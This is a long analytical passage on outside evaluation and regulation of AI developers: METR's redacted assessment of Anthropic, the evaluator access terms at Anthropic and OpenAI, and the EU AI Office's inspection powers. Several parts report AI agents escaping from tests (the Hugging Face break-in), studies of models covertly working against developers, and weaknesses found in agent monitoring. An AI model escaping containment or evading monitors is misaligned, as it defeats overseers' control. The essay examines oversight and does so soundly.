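The index cannot settle the matter either. Its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data fit a true figure just below two as well as one just above it. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic had to defend its claim that its models had not reached the threshold. METR had claimed only that a crossing was plausible, which is enough to leave the question open. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of the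 assessment and the policy, it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV, so he is responsible for the policy that contains the disputed threshold.

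McCandlish gave two reasons for not revealing exactly what drives the speed-up. The information is commercially sensitive, and publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, though he said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

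The roadmap argument is better than the usual trade-secret argument. When Cybergenetics refused to release the code of its DNA program, the main danger was that a competitor would profit from it. If Anthropic published which uses of AI save its researchers the most time, other companies could copy them, and people with no connection to Anthropic might suffer the consequences. The argument justifies withholding methods more easily than withholding results, though competitors could also use some results to work out what to try.

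But the argument for redaction gets stronger as AI gets better at AI research, because a description of how Anthropic uses it would help others more. Anthropic would then have to redact more, and the public would see the least evidence when it had the most reason to want it. It would help if Anthropic said which of the two reasons for redacting applied to each passage, as it did in March. A regulator might accept a commercial loss to Anthropic and its investors so that the public could check the evidence, but would be much more reluctant to publish a roadmap for others to follow.

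It is unclear what Anthropic would have preferred METR to find. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest sale of its kind ever. Fast progress might alarm a safety regulator but attract an investor, so the hidden evidence, unlike a failed safety test, was not necessarily bad news for the company. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

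He also promised that Anthropic would publish a report in the following weeks with its own analysis of the speed of progress and of where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the report's estimate agrees with METR's, it will add little evidence, because both draw on the same internal data. An explanation of the public wording in August and a clear statement of what comparison the threshold requires would be more useful.

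### From Anthropic's word to METR's

Before the assessment, METR and the public both had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. With access to the data, METR could check the account and depend less on Anthropic, and it disagreed with part of the account. The public still can't make that check and now depends on METR for the redacted evidence, adding a link to Hardwig's chain of trust.

METR's assessment is still worth having. It is fairly good evidence by Goldman's test, because METR changed its own view and disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold.

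METR still depended on Anthropic for information. An evaluator working from a company's figures can check them against one another and against what staff say, but it may never notice missing results if nothing else points to them. Fifteen interviews are few for a company of Anthropic's size, and employees may share the company's blind spots.

Outsiders will be able to check some of METR's claims later. If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, they can measure the models and see whether the index rose as fast as METR calculated. By the end of 2027 it should also be fairly clear whether a bottleneck slowed progress. These checks will give METR a track record by which the public can judge it, but a warning that the public can confirm only a year later comes too late to be of much use.

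A second evaluator with the same access and different funders would help sooner. METR's staff disagreed about ambiguous evidence, so another team might well read it differently, and the public would learn from the difference even if Anthropic redacted the details again. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for such a check, since it may request an outside review of the Risk Report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic could also publish the redacted evidence after a delay. A description of how its researchers worked in October 2026 would probably be much less useful to competitors two years later, and readers could then see whether METR had judged the evidence well.

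## Who sets the terms for outside evaluators of AI companies

Anthropic and METR had negotiated terms that let Anthropic remove evidence from METR's assessment and let METR tell readers what kind of evidence was missing. In 2026, AI companies and evaluators were negotiating many more terms like these.

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. The company chooses whom to invite and what they can study. It may pay them, can usually remove material from their reports, and can decline to invite them again. Any of these powers might lead even a competent evaluator with good access to avoid an awkward question.

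### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing. A company could therefore limit what an evaluator examines, even if the evaluator has full control over what its report says.

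Evaluators responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which had more than 200 signatures by mid-October. Some signatories work for organisations that hope to be embedded, so they have an interest in the terms, but many are academics with no obvious stake. At the end of September the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits them to independent evaluation but does not explain how the evaluations should work.

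### The dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

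OpenAI had asked for more than that in June. METR's (2026) post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. OpenAI may have changed its policy since then, or it may treat a short post differently from a full report.

A right to approve a report gives a company much more power than a right to redact it. An evaluator can point to a redaction, and readers can ask what was removed, but if the company refuses to approve a report, the public may never learn that it exists.

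### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in this tier, and six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems.

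SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. A trial period is a reasonable way to test whether an evaluator is careful with secrets. But Anthropic, whose report is under review, also decides whether SecureBio has passed, and SecureBio might worry that a harsh first review would hurt its chances of getting more access. Anthropic has at least announced that the review is under way, so people would notice if it never appeared.

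METR has better terms now than it had for its assessment of Anthropic's research, which it began in August. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but now it can require only narrowly defined redactions. It is unclear how much more readers will see, because Anthropic's announcement lists computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and it would be hard to explain why the company's research is speeding up without discussing both.

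### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcements at length, describes what each will do:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would detect this.
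- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds some details of Anthropic's scheme, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) examines OpenAI's. The main terms compare as follows:

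| Term | Evaluators' letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's systems, serious incidents and practices | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A set task for each assessor |
| Access | The same as senior staff who do similar risk assessments | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Materials agreed for each task |
| Exceptions | Sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | For Apollo, whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
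| Staff | Candid one-on-one conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | OpenAI selects or approves whom Apollo and Transluce can speak to |
| Redactions | A time limit and a short list of protected interests | Narrow categories, which METR can question in public | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

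Anthropic's agreement with METR matches the letter fairly closely, except that it excludes model architecture. That exclusion could matter because a model's design affects how easily people can follow its reasoning.

OpenAI's pilot falls well short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of an assessor's team. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI presents the pilot as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which are vaguer than Altman's pledge and therefore easier to meet.

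METR had also asked for more. In October it proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. The day before Anthropic's announcement, it called for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first task was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. However, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and the largest run is a sensible place to look for problems.

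The pilot still gives outsiders much more access than most had a year earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on the task. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans longer engagements, including about eight more weeks for Transluce in early 2027. A short pilot is a fair start, provided its limits don't become permanent.

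### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo has accepted an unusual rule about publishing what it learns from OpenAI's staff. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this after confirming it independently, such as from logs, or if OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

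The rule protects both readers and OpenAI by stopping an evaluator from publishing office rumours as findings. But when OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, readers have little to go on. Suppose half of the awkward things employees tell Apollo are accurate, and OpenAI attests to half of the accurate statements and none of the inaccurate ones. Out of 100 statements, it would decline 25 accurate and 50 inaccurate ones, so a declined statement would have only a one in three chance of being accurate. If OpenAI declined every time, the chance would be one in two, the same as before anyone asked. Readers therefore can't treat a refusal as an admission. It would help them more if Apollo could publish the statement as unconfirmed, next to OpenAI's reply.

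To ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. OpenAI selected the people Apollo could speak to, so it could often guess who said it, and an engineer who knows this may decide to say nothing. Boeing's authorized representatives were in a similar position because they had to give their unit a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had a recent reason to be cautious, because on 1 October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

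Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote in an open letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

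In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. The company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that.

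Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its Astra model. The company suspected the three researchers of passing design details, partly through disappearing Signal messages, to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. That month, its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

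Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the researchers sent Greenblatt confidential designs without permission, most companies would have fired them. If they told him only what an investigator needed to know, OpenAI punished them for helping a challenger. Either way, their former colleagues now know that people who worked closely with METR lost their jobs, but they don't know which rule those people broke. OpenAI has good reason not to discuss individual employees in public, but it could publish a clear rule on what staff may tell an evaluator and promise not to punish anyone who follows it.

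According to Mowshowitz, all three regard the November pilot as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access. Balesni and his colleagues are not neutral about OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point.

### Staying on good terms with the companies

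Evaluators also restrain themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, produced the outside report on the Hugging Face incident in August. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it, and Reuters reports that the two organisations also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Both organisations said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

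They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This could happen without any threat from OpenAI. The worry is reasonable, since a blunter report might have been the last one developers allowed. But a change of emphasis, such as moving a finding from the first page to the tenth, can greatly weaken the finding and is harder for readers to detect than a redaction.

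The investigators also had little time. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data, so they would not have had these transcripts if the investigation had stopped after two days. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

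METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested internal models, reviewed non-public evidence and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but had no editorial control over that version. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process, which let a company withdraw silently.

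Silent withdrawal creates the same problem as unreported tests. Readers see the four companies that stayed, but can't tell whether a fifth dropped out after seeing its private report. Being able to leave silently probably made companies more willing to join a voluntary pilot. In later editions, METR could name the participants at the start, so that companies could still leave but readers would know if they did.

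METR has so far kept its access despite criticising AI companies. Five months after METR criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report, Anthropic gave it the best terms it has given anyone. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI has since agreed in principle to a second, broader test of its monitoring. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and dropping it would embarrass either company, so a smaller organisation could not count on the same treatment.

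### Who pays the evaluators

METR can also risk offending a company because it is funded by donations. METR says it refuses donations even from employees of the leading AI companies, though those companies could still withdraw METR's free access to their models.

Few evaluators have generous donors. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in more established industries. This makes sense if the field is to grow beyond what a few foundations will support. According to the blog of Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI said in 2025 that it paid assessors with money or subsidised computing and never tied payment to the results. Such a rule prevents the crudest kind of bias, but an evaluator who wants another contract still has a reason to soften its criticism.

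Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture and has other business ties with it. The letter's signatories would allow payment that does not depend on the findings, but no other significant business between an evaluator and the company it examines. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could easily meet that condition while doing enough other business with Anthropic to fail the letter's. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which is a good argument for the letter's stricter condition.

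Goodfire's work is meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug their models, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Help with debugging may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an independent check.

The letter also asks for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unflattering report. Britain's nuclear regulator is a possible model, because the companies it inspects cover most of its costs but can't choose their inspectors. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and someone else could decide which evaluators receive the money. A company then couldn't withhold a contract from an evaluator who had criticised it, though it could still restrict access.

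### The case for confidentiality

The companies have real commercial secrets to protect, and Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could also help malicious actors. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

METR (2026) describes how it tries to prevent leaks. Its staff refer to an unreleased model only by a codename such as "playful-panda", even among colleagues who know which one it is, and only people working on an evaluation can see its code. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

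Evaluators also need some secrecy, because a developer that knows their questions in advance can prepare its model for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy even less well than developers'.

The measures against leaks that Reuters says were under discussion would have hampered the evaluators' work. One was to have company employees observe evaluators at work, which would have made private interviews impossible. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would have limited the spread of secrets, but it would also have made a small evaluator depend on a single company and prevented it from comparing the practices of several. Codenames, separate teams and personal confidentiality agreements protect secrets while interfering less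 with evaluation.

### The evaluators' remedies

Many of the letter's proposals deal with what happens after an evaluator finds something. Companies could redact reports only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and would have to do so within a time limit. Without the limit, a company could delay a report until it had replaced the model. The exception for intellectual property is the main weakness, since it can cover much of what an evaluator needs to cite.

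Evaluators could also speak directly to the company's board, which would be a useful way around redaction because the board can see evidence that the public can't. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for several evaluators at each company who can say publicly where they disagree. A company would then find it harder to benefit from choosing one lenient evaluator.

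Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the OpenAI pilot, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert the company during internal use. Stating the claims resembles the opening stage of a critical discussion, since both sides know what the company has to defend. A developer can still leave out its weakest claim, so evaluators should be able to add claims of their own.

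Disclosing the limits of an evaluation is the easiest remedy, and evaluators can do much of it themselves. METR has promised that its reports from inside Anthropic will describe their scope, access and other limitations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Readers can then judge how much weight to give a favourable report, but they still won't know what the evaluator would have found under better terms.

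Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Like those inspectors, METR has desks and laptops at the company it examines. But a bank does not choose its supervisor or negotiate what the supervisor may look at, and it can't end the inspection by declining to renew an agreement.

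## Laws that let public authorities inspect AI developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers over AI developers that are closer to those of a banking supervisor. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it chooses, and fine a company that refuses. In May, it still depended on developers to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model that month, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had not led to access.

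The Commission's AI Office exercises these powers under the AI Act. They cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over the model.

### From a question to a recall

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The company must supply it, and the Commission can impose a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The robot firm's silence about its bad trials broke no clear rule of critical discussion, but if the Commission asked for all the trials, leaving out a series would break the law. The request still has to be broad enough to cover information the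 Commission doesn't know exists.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets the Commission request corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

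The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined if it intentionally or negligently refuses documents or access, or breaks the act's other rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion.

A fine alone might not be enough to make a developer hand over evidence. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion expects to lose €2 billion in European sales if the Commission sees a certain test result. The largest fine for withholding it is €300 million, so the developer would lose less money by refusing if the fine were the only penalty. But the Commission can also order a model off the market. In urgent cases it can do so before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is a risk of serious damage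 and it finds an infringement on first examination. Unlike the EU's product liability rules, these articles do not presume that a model is unsafe when its developer withholds evidence, so the Commission would still have to justify the ban.

### Access on the Commission's terms

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission specifies the access it wants, which can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that employees have. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. OpenAI's pilot, by comparison, gives each assessor the materials agreed for its task.

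The Commission also appoints the experts. The company can object that an expert is not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment. In judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which are among the most experienced and have recently signed agreements with developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, which is sensible while there are so few alternatives.

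Articles 91 and 92 mention documents and access to models, but not interviews with staff. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, these include most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The AI Office could therefore probably question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT, but it has no explicit power to do so when it evaluates the underlying model. Yet staff interviews could have filled several of the gaps that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found.

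The regulation handles secrecy better than most voluntary contracts do. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality and describe what it has redacted. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. But the regulation does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations, so members of the public may again have to trust a body that has seen evidence they have not.

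### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

That chapter asks developers of models with systemic risk to give the AI Office a model report by the time of release. The report describes the risks, tests and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is in effect a safety case, and the AI Office has legal powers to challenge it. Developers must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter,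 since Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very small.

The company still chooses these evaluators, so the Code resembles the voluntary contracts more than it resembles an official evaluation:

| | Voluntary contract | Code of Practice | Evaluation under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | What the contract allows | What the company provides for the tests | What the Commission specifies, up to employee access or more |
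| Who chooses the evaluator | The company | The company | The Commission |
| Who pays | The company or donors | Usually the company | The Commission |
| What follows a refusal | The arrangement ends | Closer attention from the AI Office | A fine, and possibly a ban on the model |

The Code also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). It does not specify whether employees or outsiders do the assessment. Internal auditors may see far more than an outsider would, but Boeing's authorized representatives also had excellent access, and their doubts stayed inside the company.

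### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some of the leading developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

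The question about evaluators is useful because a regulator that knows how little an evaluator saw can discount a favourable report. It also makes companies accountable for the terms they negotiate with evaluators.

Euractiv says that if a company ignored a request, the Commission could send another and then impose a fine. Article 101 appears to allow a fine after the first request, so the second would be optional. Sending it would fit the Commission's general approach. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient.

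All the companies replied about safety. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission did not have complete information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

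Asking for the total number of incidents is like asking for a register of tests, because in both cases a company that leaves one out gives an incomplete answer. But Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing, and a company can't disclose what it doesn't know. To get that information, the AI Office would need to examine the logs itself or make the companies monitor their agents better.

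The AI Act may also apply to these incidents too late. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If a court agrees, the Commission can investigate an escape, but it may have no right to inspect the test environment beforehand, when better isolation could still prevent one.

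### Too few inspectors

Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Dividing the 38 safety staff equally among eight large developers would give each company fewer than five people. METR alone has six people inside Anthropic. The FAA office that failed to notice the danger of MCAS had 45 people to oversee one manufacturer.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that, in the meantime, the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed for two years, according to the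 European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can suggest questions, but the office still needs staff to read developers' answers.

Britain's nuclear regulator solved part of this problem by charging the companies it inspects. The AI Office can recover its costs too, but only for the AI systems it supervises and only in cases of non-compliance, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. So taxpayers pay for inspecting developers that turn out to have followed the rules. A regular fee from every large developer would give the office a steadier income.

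Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to demand a model and works by agreement with the companies. Yet in May 2026 The Decoder reported that it was the only public body in Europe to have tested Mythos directly. Companies have some reason to invite good testers, who may find faults the companies have missed, but they can also stop inviting them. The AI Office, by contrast, can insist on access but may not have enough people to do the testing.

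### Employees who know what to ask for

A well-staffed inspectorate can still miss a document it doesn't know exists, like TEPCO's tsunami calculation, but an employee could tell inspectors about it. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers at AI companies and for complaints from the public.

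These channels complement the power to request documents. If an engineer told the AI Office about a failed test, the office could demand the results without naming her. Asking for a full year of similar tests would be best, because a request for one obscure document might identify her to the company. Apollo has no power to demand documents from OpenAI.

California's 2025 frontier AI law protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators, so it might not have covered anything that the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI told METR, even if their account is entirely right. Protecting reports to evaluators the company has invited would close this gap, and the company could still forbid staff to share secrets with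 anyone else.

California's law relies on disclosure more than inspection. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but they do not have to use outside evaluators. The penalty for each violation is up to $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act adds a state office to oversee developers, but it also depends largely on what companies write and report. The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than either law, because a company that turned an evaluator away would break a promise but no legal requirement.

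Legislators can also require companies to hire private auditors, so that the state needs to recruit fewer specialists. The value of these audits depends largely on who picks the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Without such safeguards, a compulsory audit could provide as little assurance as QinetiQ's sign-off on the Nimrod safety case.

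### Security, science and speed

A developer could object that giving officials a copy of its model creates one more place it could be stolen from. According to The Decoder, the Commission said in May only that it would take the necessary precautions. It has since required its experts to maintain security protocols, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing a report by Heise, says the Commission is building its own secure test environments.

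The Commission's new power to order a company to stop recording how inspectors use a model makes the problem harder. Such an order keeps the inspectors' tests secret, but those records might also be how the company would notice a thief using an inspector's password. The Commission should at least keep its own records. For the most sensitive material, it may be safer to send a few inspectors to the company than to move the model. The AI Office is already consulting experts about embedded evaluations (the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites them to a workshop).

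Critics can also fairly say that nobody yet knows how to test these models reliably. Brundage and colleagues accept that their two highest levels of assurance, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. Full legal access therefore can't deliver certainty. But an inspector can learn much of what it needs to know without reliable model tests. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models from audits of the systems and management around them, such as access controls, monitoring and the authority to stop a release. They judge that the second kind is cheaper, goes out of date more slowly and depends less on scarce AI specialists. A small office could sensibly start with those audits, though it would learn little about whether a model could sabotage its developer's work.

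Inspections might also slow down development, which is a serious objection to licensing, but the AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without waiting for approval. So far, delays have mostly affected the regulator. The Commission's second set of questions came 74 days after the first, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. By the time the AI Office has read the answers and arranged an evaluation, the developer may have replaced the model.

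The Commission could move faster, but it is also under political pressure. Soares reports that after it fined Google €890 million under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its new powers with confidence, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a similar appeal to EU leaders in November. The Commission can send questions to OpenAI and Anthropic with little political risk, but it would take a large one by ordering an American company to withdraw its best model. A company that doubts the Commission would ever give that order has less reason to answer its questions fully.
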